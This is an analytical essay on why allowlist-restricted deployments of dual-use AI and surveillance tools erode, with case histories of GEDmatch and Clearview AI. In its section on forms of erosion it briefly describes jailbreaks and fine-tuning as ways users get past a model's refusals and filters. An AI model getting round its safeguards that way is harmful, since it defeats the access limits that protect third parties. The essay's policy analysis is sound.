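# Why allowlist-scoped deployments of dual-use AI capabilities tend to erode

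## What an allowlist-scoped deployment is, and what counts as erosion

In an allowlist-scoped deployment of an AI capability, the provider lists what it permits and refuses everything else by default. The users, subjects and tasks on the list make up the deployment's scope. Providers mostly use this arrangement for dual-use capabilities, which serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Finding software flaws is the usual example, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require the skill to find it. Biological capabilities are also dual-use. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the application page for one access program, describes its models' biological abilities as helpful for developing treatments, but also as something people could misuse to cause harm.

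An allowlist lets a provider sell such an ability to some people without selling it to everyone. This works only while the list restricts who gets access, and a list can stop doing that even if its wording never changes.

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) points out that AI is dual-use on two levels. People can use an existing system for good or bad purposes, and they can modify a system built only for good purposes to serve bad ones. A provider therefore needs to control modification and copying as well as use (who may do what, and why), or users will remove the controls on use.

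### Allowlists and blocklists

The opposite of an allowlist is a blocklist, which lists what the provider forbids and permits everything else by default. Older texts call the two a whitelist and a blacklist. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) security glossary defines an allowlist as "a documented list of specific elements that are allowed, per policy decision." Its definition of a blocklist is the same, except that "blocked" replaces "allowed." Neither definition covers the important difference, which is what happens to things on neither list.

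In computer security, antivirus software blocks known bad programs and lets all others run, whereas an application allowlist lets only known good programs run, as *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) explains. The guide's simplest example is a public kiosk where only a web browser and the machine's own security software can run. A program nobody has seen before will run on a computer with only antivirus protection but not on the kiosk.

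Saltzer and Schroeder named the principle behind the kiosk "fail-safe defaults" in their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. They argued that access decisions should be based on permission rather than exclusion, partly because the designers of any large system will overlook some cases, and it is safer to refuse access in those cases. They also argued that a mistake in an allowlist tends to shut out someone who should have access, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a blocklist tends to let in someone who shouldn't, which can go unnoticed for a long time in normal use.

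A commercial AI provider learns of wrongful refusals through customer complaints, but a complaint from a customer refused by mistake looks a lot like one from a customer who is outside the scope and wants to be included.

Allowlists also take more work to run. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that an organization will need dedicated staff to maintain one, and that a product might be unsuitable if administrators had to disable it every time they installed a security update. They add that a list's effectiveness depends on the attribute it checks. If the software checks only filenames, an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a harmless one.

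For these reasons, few people propose allowlists for everything. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI for cyber defense, describes a range from promoting access to low-risk capabilities, through managed access, to "deny by default," where only a few chosen defenders get the most dangerous ones. Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* likewise ties the strictness of access to the risk of each tool. *Asymmetry by Design* also raises the main objection to the strict end of the range, which is that a provider who denies a capability to all defenders may leave them exposed to attackers who have found something similar elsewhere.

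### What a list can cover

A list of users determines who may have the capability. For example, Project Glasswing gives selected organizations a model with strong hacking skills so that they can repair their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported roughly 50 partners, with about 150 more to come. A list of subjects determines whom or what customers may use the system on. Google Cloud's *Celebrity recognition*, for instance, compares faces only with a gallery of celebrities that Google has compiled. A list of tasks determines what work the system will do, as with an airline's assistant that handles bookings and baggage but declines to help with a tax return.

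Many services combine these, so an allowlist can erode in one respect while it holds in another. A face recognition company could keep the same gallery of permitted faces for ten years and still change the service greatly by accepting police forces as customers.

### How providers enforce a list

Contract terms are the lightest way to enforce an allowlist. The customer promises to keep to the permitted uses, and the provider can close the account or go to court if the customer breaks that promise. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, would allow the release of some mid-level models under licenses that restrict their use. Such a license is legally binding, but it does not physically prevent other uses.

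Under vetted access, only people or organizations whose identity and purpose the provider has checked can use a capability. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, for example, says that a subscription alone does not give an organization access to the life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind; the organization also needs approval. A person judges the applicant's need before granting access, but vetting alone cannot control what users do after they are approved.

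A provider can enforce an allowlist through limits built into the product, as long as the model stays on the provider's own servers. Customers then use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. Every request goes through the provider's servers, so the provider can log it, refuse it or cut the customer off. Many providers add a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that scans requests or answers for forbidden material and blocks what it flags. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a refinement in which the system checks a user's permission only when a request involves a dual-use capability, so most users are never checked.

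A developer can sell the same model under two different sets of limits. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is for general release, with a blocklist of risky areas where safeguards block or limit it. The abilities behind those safeguards are available through Mythos, but only to an allowlist of vetted organizations.

The remaining method is to train the limit into the model. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, or filter its training data so that it never learns the dangerous material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such filtering as a way to make models harder to repurpose for harm later. In Shevlane's example, a developer who does not want people to use a language model for medical diagnosis could either strip medical text from the training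 data or leave the model alone and reject any applicant who plans to diagnose patients.

Which of these methods still work depends heavily on who holds the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. Anybody with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Vetting and API checks don't apply to downloaded copies, which leaves only the license and whatever limits the developer trained into the model. Developers use fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, to teach a model to refuse requests, and other people can use it to undo that training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that open-weight models have "no undo button," since the developer cannot recall the copies.

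Withholding part of the software does not help much either. Shevlane describes DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive answers and so published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could find substitute code online. They had either too little to use the chatbot at all or everything they needed to use it fully, and Shevlane concludes that no amount of selective disclosure gives users just enough to do only good things.

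### Three forms of erosion and four routes to them

Erosion is the loss of an allowlist's restricting effect. It takes three forms.

In formal widening, the owner changes the list so that it permits more. This is the easiest form to document because it usually leaves a dated text, such as a new usage policy. Saltzer and Schroeder noted the weakness in the 1970s. To find out whether a person can reach a file, one has to check the list, then who may change the list, then who may change that permission. In a commercial AI service, the provider usually controls the list and also earns money from each customer on it.

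A breach is use outside the permitted scope while the allowlist remains in force. The best-known technique is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something it was instructed or trained to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaking as writing prompts to get past safeguards and draw out harmful content. An approved customer can also commit a breach by straying into an unlisted use. People discover breaches only if they keep records and review them, so the number of known breaches is a minimum.

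Replacement happens when an equivalent capability becomes available from someone who does not apply the list. The restriction is then worth little, even if the owner has kept every rule and caught every intruder. *Asymmetry by Design* concedes that access restrictions cannot fully keep similar capabilities from adversaries, who may use open models just behind the best ones or develop their own. It also mentions theft of the model, which would be a breach rather than replacement. Equivalence is hard to judge, because a rival model that matches the restricted one on a public test may still fall short of it in real work.

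Four routes lead to these outcomes: customer demand, jailbreaks, rivals and fine-tuning. Most of them can end in more than one way.

| Route | Formal widening | Breach | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer demand | The owner adds users or uses that customers ask for | An approved customer puts the system to an unlisted use | – |
| Jailbreaks | – | A user gets past the model's refusals or the product's filters | – |
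| Rivals | The owner loosens the list to keep up with a competitor | – | A competitor offers the capability without the list |
| Fine-tuning | – | A user retrains the restricted model to remove its limits | Someone trains an open-weight model up to the restricted capability |

Fine-tuning belongs in the breach column even for models that never leave the provider's servers, because some providers let customers fine-tune through the API. Function creep can also fall in more than one column. The term comes from the study of surveillance and means the gradual use of a system for purposes other than the one it was introduced for. It counts as formal widening if the owner rewrites the list to match the new purpose, and as a breach if users drift to that purpose without a change to the list.

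### Telling planned widening from erosion

An allowlist can grow without eroding. One definition of allowlisting that NIST reproduces, from guidance for US national security systems, combines refusal by default with a clear and timely process for adding exceptions, so growth is part of the design. A cautious developer may also start with a small group to test whether the safeguards work before admitting a larger group.

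Widening an allowlist is planned, and does not count as erosion, if the owner stated the condition for widening beforehand and then met it. Policy writers call this structure an if-then commitment, in which someone specifies in advance what they will do when a defined condition holds. A hope of opening up more broadly one day does not qualify, because it gives no way to show that the time has not yet come.

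Suppose a company sells a protein-design model to 40 vetted laboratories. In January it announces that any accredited university may join once outside testers have spent 300 hours trying and failing to get a toxin design past the safety classifier. If the testers report in September that they have spent 300 hours without a success, and the company then admits the universities, that is planned widening. If the testers instead get through twice, a rival launches a similar product that month, and the company admits the universities anyway, that is erosion, specifically formal widening prompted by a rival.

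Suppose instead that the testers get through twice, the company rewrites its condition in October to tolerate up to five successes, and it admits the universities in November. This should fail the test, although it passes on a literal reading because the new condition also came before the widening. The condition that counts is the one the company published before it knew the results.

If a company never publishes a condition for widening its list, the test counts any widening as erosion, even if the company did an excellent safety review in private and the change is safe. This is because outsiders cannot distinguish that company from one that gave in to its sales department. A company can also pass by setting itself a trivial condition and meeting it. A pass therefore shows only that the company kept to its plan, and judging whether the plan was good requires separate evidence about the safeguards.

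The number of users can also be a misleading measure of erosion. If the invented company admits a forty-first laboratory under the same published checks as the first 40, more people have the model, but the list hasn't eroded because the rule is the same. The list has eroded if the company quietly dropped one of the checks before admitting that laboratory.

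## Theory: why a list of permitted uses might be expected to widen

The main reasons to expect an allowlist to widen come from the study of surveillance, law and industrial safety. These theories are about police databases, gun laws and accidents at work, so each needs some adapting before it applies to an AI company deciding whom to serve.

### Function creep

"Function creep" was long more a complaint than a theory. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper analyzing it. Koops defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system is properly there to do. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, this imperceptibility separates function creep from ordinary innovation, because people don't acknowledge that the system has changed in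 kind and so never have the debate that such a change deserves.

A system can usually do more than its owner introduced it to do. Each new use looks like a small extension of an existing one, so it passes without the argument that a large change would cause. After enough small extensions, the system serves purposes that nobody openly approved.

The premise about spare ability fits AI very well, because a provider with an allowlist typically takes a general model and blocks most of what it could do. Allowing a new use may therefore need no engineering. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz goes further and argues that creep is the normal condition of algorithmic systems, because their makers build them to be repurposed.

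The premise that the changes are small is weaker. A company that opens its model to a new class of customers usually has to tell them, and an openly debated change is not function creep in Koops's sense. We should therefore expect creep mostly within vague entries. If a list permits "security research," the work customers do under that heading can change a great deal without anyone editing the list.

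The argument also leaves out the people who extend the list. Dahl and Sætnan (2009), in *It all happened so slowly*, a study of Norway's police DNA database, attributed creep partly to inventive users and partly to moral standards that shift once a system is in place. Bøge and Lauritsen (2017), in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, object to the idea that a technology spreads by its own momentum until something stops it. They argue that somebody has to take it up and get laws, software and colleagues to fit. Their example of failure is the European Union's plan to link its members' police DNA databases by August 2011. Some countries had no database, others had incompatible software, and five years after the deadline the network was still only partly working. If they are right, creep depends on whether someone has a reason to push for it and faces few obstacles.

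### How one permission leads to the next

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any case where you like decision A and oppose decision B, but supporting A makes other people more likely to bring about B. The definition applies even where a clear line separates A from B, because the practical question is whether other people will stop at that line. Of the many mechanisms Volokh describes, lowered cost and precedent matter most for allowlists.

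According to the argument from lowered cost, some people oppose B only because it is expensive, and doing A covers most of the expense. B can therefore win approval after A even if it would have been rejected before, without anybody changing their mind about whether B is right.

Volokh illustrates this with police cameras on street lamps. Under A, the police install cameras but soon recycle the tapes. B adds permanent archives and face recognition. In his hypothetical electorate, 20% want no cameras, 20% want A but not B, and 60% want B. However, 30% of each group that wants cameras think the system costs too much. A proposal to go straight to B therefore fails with 42% of the vote, while a proposal for A passes with 56% because people who want B will settle for A. Once the cameras are up, expense is no longer an objection and B gets 60%, so the voters who wanted only A have helped bring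 about the result they like least.

To serve its first vetted customers, a provider has to hire people to check identities, write contract terms and build logging. After that, admitting another kind of customer may take only a few hours of a reviewer's time. Managers who opposed the program because it was too expensive then have no reason to oppose its growth, though those who thought it too dangerous still do.

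A decision to allow A becomes a precedent for B when the reason given for A would also cover B, and later decision makers remember the reason but forget its limits. Volokh's example is *Smith v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that police didn't need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialed, partly because callers knew phone companies kept such records. Twenty-two years later, when Congress debated tracking people's internet use, both sides cited the case, but almost nobody mentioned that part of the reasoning, which didn't fit the internet.

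Some rules also erode because the people applying them are reluctant to keep making fine distinctions. A court that creates an exception for especially serious crimes must then decide which crimes are serious. Volokh observes that judges are reluctant to overrule legislatures on how serious a crime is, so they may apply the exception to more and more offenses.

Volokh says that "none of these processes works automatically or deterministically." Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, likewise say that one step makes the next more likely but not inevitable. The camera example depends on its percentages. If 30% of voters wanted A alone and 50% wanted B, A would still pass with 56%, but B would then get only 50%, short of the 55% that Volokh elsewhere requires for a change in the law.

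People who expect permitted uses to widen can also deliberately make the next expansion expensive. Volokh suggests buying cameras that are incompatible with face recognition. An AI developer can similarly filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that widening the list later would mean training the model again.

### GEDmatch: an exception that became a rule

People who have had their DNA analyzed elsewhere can upload the results to GEDmatch, a free website, to look for relatives. The site helped to solve the Golden State Killer case in April 2018. The next month it published new terms, quoted at the time by Cruwys news (2018), that set an allowlist of tasks for police. Police could use the site to find the perpetrator of "a violent crime against another individual" or to identify a dead person's remains. BuzzFeed News reported that, in practice, the terms restricted searches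 for perpetrators to homicides and sexual assaults.

Then someone strangled a 71-year-old organist from behind while she was practicing alone in a Utah church, and left her for dead. Because she survived, the police had no right to search GEDmatch. DNAeXplained's *GEDmatch implements required opt in for law enforcement matching* (2019) points out that the case would have been within the guidelines if she had died.

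They first asked Parabon NanoLabs, a company that runs such searches, but it declined because of GEDmatch's terms. The detective then went to GEDmatch directly. The Legal Genealogist's *GEDmatch can no longer be trusted* reproduces the site's statement that its owners heard the violent details, decided that the attacker could be a serious danger to the public, and offered Parabon permission. The search led through a great-uncle's profile to a 17-year-old boy, whom police arrested in April 2019.

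GEDmatch had not told its users about the exception. They learned of it from court papers, and The Legal Genealogist's *Law enforcement matching now opt-in only* describes a "firestorm." On May 18, 2019, GEDmatch changed its terms to permit police searches for "murder, nonnegligent manslaughter, aggravated rape, robbery, or aggravated assault." The same day, it set every profile to exclude police searches unless the owner opted in. This affected 1.25 million DNA kits, according to Genetic Literacy Project.

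The list of crimes changed much as the theory of precedent would predict. The owners first made an exception for one assault, allowing a search that breached their own list. Within weeks of the arrest, they formally widened the list to cover aggravated assaults in general. They also added robbery, which the exception had not involved.

The consent rule changed in the opposite direction. Before May 18, police investigating a listed crime could search more than a million profiles. On that day the number fell to zero, and it could rise again only as people opted in. The list of crimes alone is therefore a misleading measure of police access to GEDmatch, because the list broadened while access, for the moment, nearly ended.

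The case is weaker evidence for precedent than it first appears. Curtis Rogers, one of the founders, told PBS that the change was under discussion before the Utah case, so the protest may only have hurried it. The owners may also have believed all along that a near-fatal assault belonged on the list, as the phrase "violent crime" in the 2018 terms suggests. If so, the exception reflected their existing view rather than changing it.

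At FamilyTreeDNA, a DNA testing company that had also given police access, public anger led instead to an allowlist. The Legal Genealogist's *An opt-out system for police matching* recounts that the company responded to criticism by limiting police to homicide, sexual assault, abduction and the identification of remains, and by letting customers opt out of police matching.

### Drift toward the limit

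Somebody made a decision in the GEDmatch case, but a list can also weaken through daily practice, without any decision that anyone would remember. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes this kind of change in organizations that do dangerous work.

Rasmussen argued that ordinary practice moves toward the limit of safe operation because managers press for lower costs, workers look for ways to do the job with less effort, and the limit is hard to see until someone crosses it. A caption from his paper, reproduced in Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), reads that under strong pressures behavior will "very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance." According to Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, Rasmussen also held that people never follow rules to the letter. An investigator who compares an accident with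 the rulebook will therefore always find an error.

A reviewer who vets applicants for a restricted biology model might phone every applicant's employer in the first month. After 300 honest applicants, the reviewer phones only when the employer is unfamiliar. A year later, a university email address is enough. The written list has not changed, but people outside its scope can now get in.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* tests the idea by simulation, and its simulated organization drifts as Rasmussen described. This is modest support, because the modelers built Rasmussen's pressures into the simulation. The result shows that those pressures would be enough to cause drift, but not how strong they are in a real company.

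Drift may be harder to notice in an allowlist than in a factory. A factory running near its limit has leaks and near misses that warn people, but a wrongly approved customer looks like any other customer and may never do anything that attracts attention. However, a provider can hand some of the checking to software, which applies the same checks however long the queue is. The drift would then have to come from the people who set the software's thresholds.

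Those people may have what looks like a good reason to lower them. Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), by the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi, describes how Swedish legislators weakened protections because the protections hindered surveillance. A 2007 law let the Security Service put a person under preventive surveillance only if there were "particular reasons to assume" that the person would commit certain serious crimes. An evaluation found that the service could seldom meet that standard, and a lower one, based on "significant risk," took effect in 2015. The law's purpose did not change. The equivalent in a vetted access program would be a manager who relaxes a check because it rejects many good applicants.

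### The refused customer

When a company refuses a customer, it immediately loses a known amount of revenue. The harm that customer might do is uncertain, probably some way off, and would fall mostly on people outside the company. If managers judge each request by its effect on the company, they will approve some requests that do more harm than good. The list will then widen through approvals that each looked reasonable.

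Suppose a contract would bring a company $200,000 in profit but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a misuse that does $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500,000, so society would be better off if the company refused. But if the company would pay for only 5% of the damage, its expected loss is $25,000, and it does better by accepting.

Experience may not correct the mistake. Volokh notes that people tend to overrate a policy when its benefits are quick and easy to count while its costs are diffuse or fall on people unaware of them. A year of sales with no known disaster looks like proof that the wider list is safe, even though at odds of 1 in 10,000 a year without disaster was nearly certain.

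The asymmetry doesn't require a financial motive. GEDmatch was free, and Rogers had wanted to do all he could to help the police, according to CNN's *How a Utah assault case upended the cutting-edge DNA website*. The owners heard from a detective about a particular victim and attacker, but not from the million or so people whose consent they were stretching.

Liability, reputation and regulation can, however, keep a company from allowing more uses. In the invented example, the company refuses the contract once it expects to pay more than 40% of the damage. If courts would make it pay half, its expected loss is $250,000. Lost trust can have the same effect without a court. The Legal Genealogist withdrew an earlier recommendation of GEDmatch in the week of the protest, and Rogers told Science News that the opt-in rule was meant to strengthen the whole field in the long run (*Genealogy companies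 could struggle to keep clients' data from police*). The law can also take the choice away from the company, as when a settlement limited which customers the face search company Clearview AI could sell to.

Liability deters a provider only if someone can trace the harm back to its model, and a company can't pay out more than it owns, which matters when the damage runs to billions. Concern for reputation deters only uses that the public finds out about. The commercial argument therefore gives good reason to expect customers to push for a wider list, but whether the provider widens it depends on the law and on how visible the harm would be, and both differ a lot between industries.

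### A toy model

None of these theories gives a speed. A simple calculation shows why that is a serious omission.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each month an allowlist has a 2% chance of formal widening under customer demand, a 1% chance of a serious breach, and a 4% chance of replacement by a rival's equivalent product. If these chances are independent and constant, the probability that the list remains intact after one month is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.96, or about 0.931. After 24 months, it is 0.931 to the 24th power, or about 18%.

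| Invented monthly chances (demand, breach, replacement) | Intact after 12 months | Intact after 24 months | Intact after 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 1%, 4% | 43% | 18% | 1% |
| 2%, 1%, none | 70% | 48% | 16% |
| 0.2%, 0.1%, 0.4% | 92% | 85% | 66% |

In every row the chance of survival eventually falls to zero, as it does for any constant monthly chance of erosion above zero. "Allowlists tend to erode" is therefore true of both the top row, where half of all lists are gone in about ten months, and the bottom row, where that takes more than eight years. For a company that wants to give defenders a two-year head start, an allowlist would work very well at the bottom row's rate but would probably not be worth adopting at the top row's. Without a rate, the claim is of very little use, and no surviving list could refute it.

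With the figures in the top row, preventing every breach would raise a provider's 24-month chance only from 18% to 23%, because most of the risk would still come from rivals. Replacement is also the route whose rate is easiest to estimate from evidence, since researchers have measured how long rivals take to catch up.

### When the routes interact and the rates change

In practice, the routes are not independent. If widenings and breaches happened only in months when a rival also launched, the 24-month figure would rise from 18% to 38%, because the bad events would fall in fewer months. If no two kinds of event ever shared a month, it would be 17.5%. Overlap within a month therefore makes the original estimate too low, if anything.

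A list is less likely to last when one event makes another more likely. Considering formal widening alone, if the owner has a 2% chance of widening the list each month, the chance that it is unchanged after 24 months is 62%. But a rival's launch, which still has a 4% chance of happening each month, might raise the monthly chance of widening to 8% from then on, because customers can threaten to leave. In that case, the chance that the list is unchanged after 24 months falls to 41%.

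Bøge and Lauritsen describe a sequence of this kind in Denmark's police DNA database. When it opened in 2000, the law let police register people charged with a limited set of serious crimes, such as homicide, sexual assault and arson, but not burglary. The law also let police store unidentified DNA from any crime scene, and a new laboratory technique could extract DNA from a cigarette butt. That autumn, police on the island of Bornholm began collecting butts and soft-drink bottles at burglaries. An early match led to a man whom they eventually charged with 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method, and by 2004 burglary traces outnumbered everything else in the database. In 2005 parliament extended registration to burglars and most other people charged with crimes that carried prison sentences. Because police were already using the database for burglaries, which legislators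 had never discussed and which was legal only through a loophole, the extension seemed only to bring the law into line with practice.

The rate at which a list widens can also change. Sweden first allowed preventive surveillance in the early 1970s, under a terrorism law that applied to foreigners whom the state wanted to deport but could not, usually no more than three people a year. Parliamentary committees considered wider powers in the late 1980s, after the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme, and rejected them. The limit held until 2007, when the government extended such surveillance well beyond that group and cited the old law as precedent. Further loosenings followed in 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2019. An estimate made in 2000 would have put the rate near zero, far below the rate after 2007 of about one change every three years.

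The monthly chance of erosion can also fall over time. Suppose the combined chance starts at the toy model's 6.9% and shrinks by a tenth each month, perhaps because the provider repairs weaknesses and customers get used to the rules. About 53% of lists would then be intact after 24 months, and about half would never erode at all. Eventual erosion is certain if the monthly chance stays above some fixed positive minimum, but not if it shrinks fast enough, and none of the theories gives a reason to rule out such a decline.

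The toy model also unrealistically assumes that a list never recovers. Between December 2012 and September 2013, the British government destroyed about 7.75 million DNA samples and deleted about 1.77 million profiles from its police database to comply with a new law. Skinner and Wienroth, who describe this in *Was this an ending?*, argue that the stricter regime helped to secure the database's future. The government could destroy the samples because it held them. An AI provider can likewise close accounts and restore a check it had dropped, but it cannot recall a model that a rival has released.

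## Case histories: face search at Clearview AI, PimEyes and Meta

A face search service uses a photo of someone's face to find other photos of that person. The software turns each face into a string of numbers, based on features such as the distance between the eyes, and compares it with the numbers for faces the company has already collected, usually from the web. The same search can identify a child in an abuse video or help a stalker find out where a stranger works.

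Clearview AI has tried to address this by restricting who may search, while PimEyes has tried restricting whom people may search for. Meta gave up face matching, then brought it back for a few listed tasks.

### Clearview AI's first customers

By February 2020, Clearview AI, a New York startup, said it had copied more than 3 billion photos from Facebook, YouTube and other sites. That month its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told Fox Business that the product was "strictly for law enforcement." By the end of the month, BuzzFeed News had analyzed company logs supplied by an anonymous source and found that people at 2,228 organizations in 27 countries had opened accounts and run nearly 500,000 searches.

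More than 200 companies had Clearview accounts. The department store Macy's was a paying customer and had run more than 6,000 searches. Bank of America had run more than 1,900, although the bank insisted it had never been a client. The logs also included two American high schools and the sovereign wealth fund of the United Arab Emirates. Clearview's lawyer replied that the information contained "numerous inaccuracies" but did not identify any.

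Most of these organizations paid nothing. Clearview gave out free trials, most of them for 30 days and often to individual employees, and encouraged police officers to invite their colleagues. Its code of conduct required users to have their employer's authorization, but many employers did not know that their staff were using the software. Officers of the New York Police Department ran more than 11,000 searches, the most of any organization in the logs, though the department had no contract. A spokesperson said that the department's practices neither authorized such services nor specifically prohibited them. The department seems not to have decided whether officers could use only the services it had authorized, as under an allowlist, or any service it had not prohibited, as under a blocklist.

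The police department in Raleigh, North Carolina, a paying customer, banned the use of Clearview on February 11, 2020, after failing to get the company to comply fully with an audit. Officers broke the ban by signing up for free trials, which Clearview's marketing made easy.

Shops and banks were already in the logs when Ton-That said that the product was strictly for law enforcement. The early history is therefore better described as an inaccurate claim about a list than as erosion, because the list had never kept these customers out. Clearview also sought them out itself, rather than giving in to pressure from customers it had refused.

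### The 2022 settlement

In May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several other groups sued Clearview under an Illinois law that requires companies to get written consent before collecting a person's faceprint. The two sides settled, and a judge signed the resulting order on May 11, 2022, according to the ACLU.

The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* with Clearview permanently bars the company from giving private companies or individuals in the United States access to its database, whether paid or free, except where Illinois law allows it. Clearview also may not serve government employees acting outside their official duties. In Illinois, for five years, it may not serve state or local agencies, including the police, or any private company, even one that the law exempts. Clearview also agreed to stop giving trials to individual officers without their employers' knowledge,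 according to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*.

The agreement has wide exceptions. Clearview can still provide its database to banks, and it can sell companies its matching algorithm without the database, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The agreement does not restrict federal agencies, even those with offices in Illinois, or police outside the state. Clearview had to delete the face data it held from the years when it served private customers, but the agreement allowed it to recreate that data, and the plaintiffs acknowledged that it might already have done so. The nationwide ban also lapses if lawmakers change the law to permit private sales.

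Clearview AI announced, correctly, that the settlement did not change its current business of serving government agencies. But the settlement did make the list narrower and easier to enforce on the private side. The restriction to government customers had previously been only something the chief executive said in interviews, and now the plaintiffs could go back to court if Clearview broke it.

But the settlement restricts which organizations may search without specifying what a permitted agency may search for. The growth documented in contracts and internal records since the settlement has come from government agencies finding more uses for the service, which the settlement does not prevent.

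The Illinois ban expires in May 2027. The two sides agreed on that date in advance, so if police there then sign up, it will count as planned widening. However, the ban will end whether or not the service has become safer.

### ICE: from child exploitation to assaults on officers

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has been a Clearview customer since June 2019. Its successive contracts look like a clear example of a slippery slope.

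| Date | Purchase | Purpose or access described |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Three accounts | Pilot in the Child Exploitation Investigations Unit |
| August 2020 | $224,000 | Child exploitation and "ongoing criminal investigations" |
| 2021 | $2.3 million over three years | Wider access across the agency |
| September 2025 | Up to $9.2 million over as many as four years | Child sexual exploitation and assaults on officers |

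The 2020 description comes from Ton-That, quoted in Biometric Update's *Clearview AI wins biometrics contract with U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. "Ongoing criminal investigations" could cover almost anything ICE's investigators do. Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract* gives the later sums and describes the 2025 award as larger than the earlier ones in size and scope.

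Internal records suggest that ICE's use of Clearview AI expanded less gradually. ACLU Northern California and three other groups requested the records in October 2020 and began to receive them after a lawsuit. According to ACLU Northern California's *Records Provide More Insight into ICE Use of Clearview AI*, staff were already discussing use for "any other criminal or person-of-interest categories" on June 20, 2019, the day before ICE bought its first accounts. In February 2020, a manager in the child exploitation unit wrote that the unit had only recently learned that field agents were using the tool, and the unit asked field offices to identify everyone who had it. The logs that BuzzFeed News analyzed that month contained about 60 ICE accounts with more than 8,000 searches.

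ICE told BuzzFeed News at the time that its investigators used face recognition primarily in child exploitation and other cybercrime cases. By June 2020, staff were discussing arrests in an identity theft investigation, which an ICE presentation linked to Clearview. A center that investigates immigration benefit fraud had also used Clearview. A March 2021 memo permitted its use in "certain types of criminal investigations" that met defined parameters. ICE's use of Clearview therefore expanded before the written terms did, much as Danish police were collecting DNA at burglaries years before parliament let them register burglars.

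It is unclear whether this was function creep or ICE had meant to use the tool widely all along. The June 2019 discussion suggests that at least some staff regarded child exploitation as the first use rather than the limit. If so, the early public description was misleading, but the agency's purposes changed less than the contracts imply. The evidence is thin. ACLU Northern California was campaigning against the contracts, and its account quotes only fragments. EPIC (2021), a privacy group, published some of the emails, which confirm purchases in June and September 2019, but ICE blacked out the answer to a colleague who had asked for a detailed justification.

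An internal review on June 27, 2019 found that Clearview was "privacy sensitive" and needed a formal privacy assessment. ICE did not issue the assessment for nearly a year, and it bought more licenses in the meantime.

ICE had defended Clearview's tool as a way to rescue children, but the 2025 award, unlike the earlier ones, also targets people accused of attacking officers. 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition* reproduces the procurement record, which gives the purpose as identifying victims and offenders in child sexual exploitation cases and in "assaults against law enforcement officers." 404 Media points out that this covers people who clash with ICE's officers during deportation operations, and that authorities have repeatedly alleged such assaults only for the charges to be dropped or reduced later.

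This wording still does not limit ICE to those two purposes. The pre-award document, quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *HSI* entry, referred to "a broad range of investigations." Stating the reason for a purchase in a procurement record does not make Clearview's software block other searches.

Spending is also a poor measure of scope. ICE's 2021 license cost about $770,000 a year, and its 2025 award could cost three times as much, about $2.3 million a year. But prices seem to have risen steeply. The Atlanta police paid $2,000 per license in 2019, and the border agency agreed to pay $15,000 per license in 2026. Those licenses may have differed, but some of the growth in ICE's spending could reflect higher prices rather than more searches.

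ICE's permitted uses of Clearview were formally widened in response to customer demand. Unusually, the customer, ICE, was rewriting its own list of purposes. Clearview didn't have to change its list of permitted users, because ICE was on it from the start.

### The border agency

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) also moved from informal use to a formal program. In the 2020 logs, its staff had nearly 280 accounts and had run almost 7,500 searches without any paid arrangement. In June 2025 it bought access for Border Patrol sectors in Spokane ($30,000) and Yuma ($15,000). Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* describes a February 2026 contract document that provided 15 licenses for $225,000, to go to the agency's National Targeting Center and Border Patrol intelligence units. FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network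 analysis’ with Clearview AI* reported that the one-year term would probably begin in September.

The 2026 border contract has a broader purpose, which is to help CBP "identify, target, screen, and interdict" passengers. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary, analysts would use Clearview in their daily intelligence work, not only for investigations. Screening can start with a traveler whom nobody yet suspects of anything, whereas investigators in a child exploitation case start with a crime and a face they need to identify.

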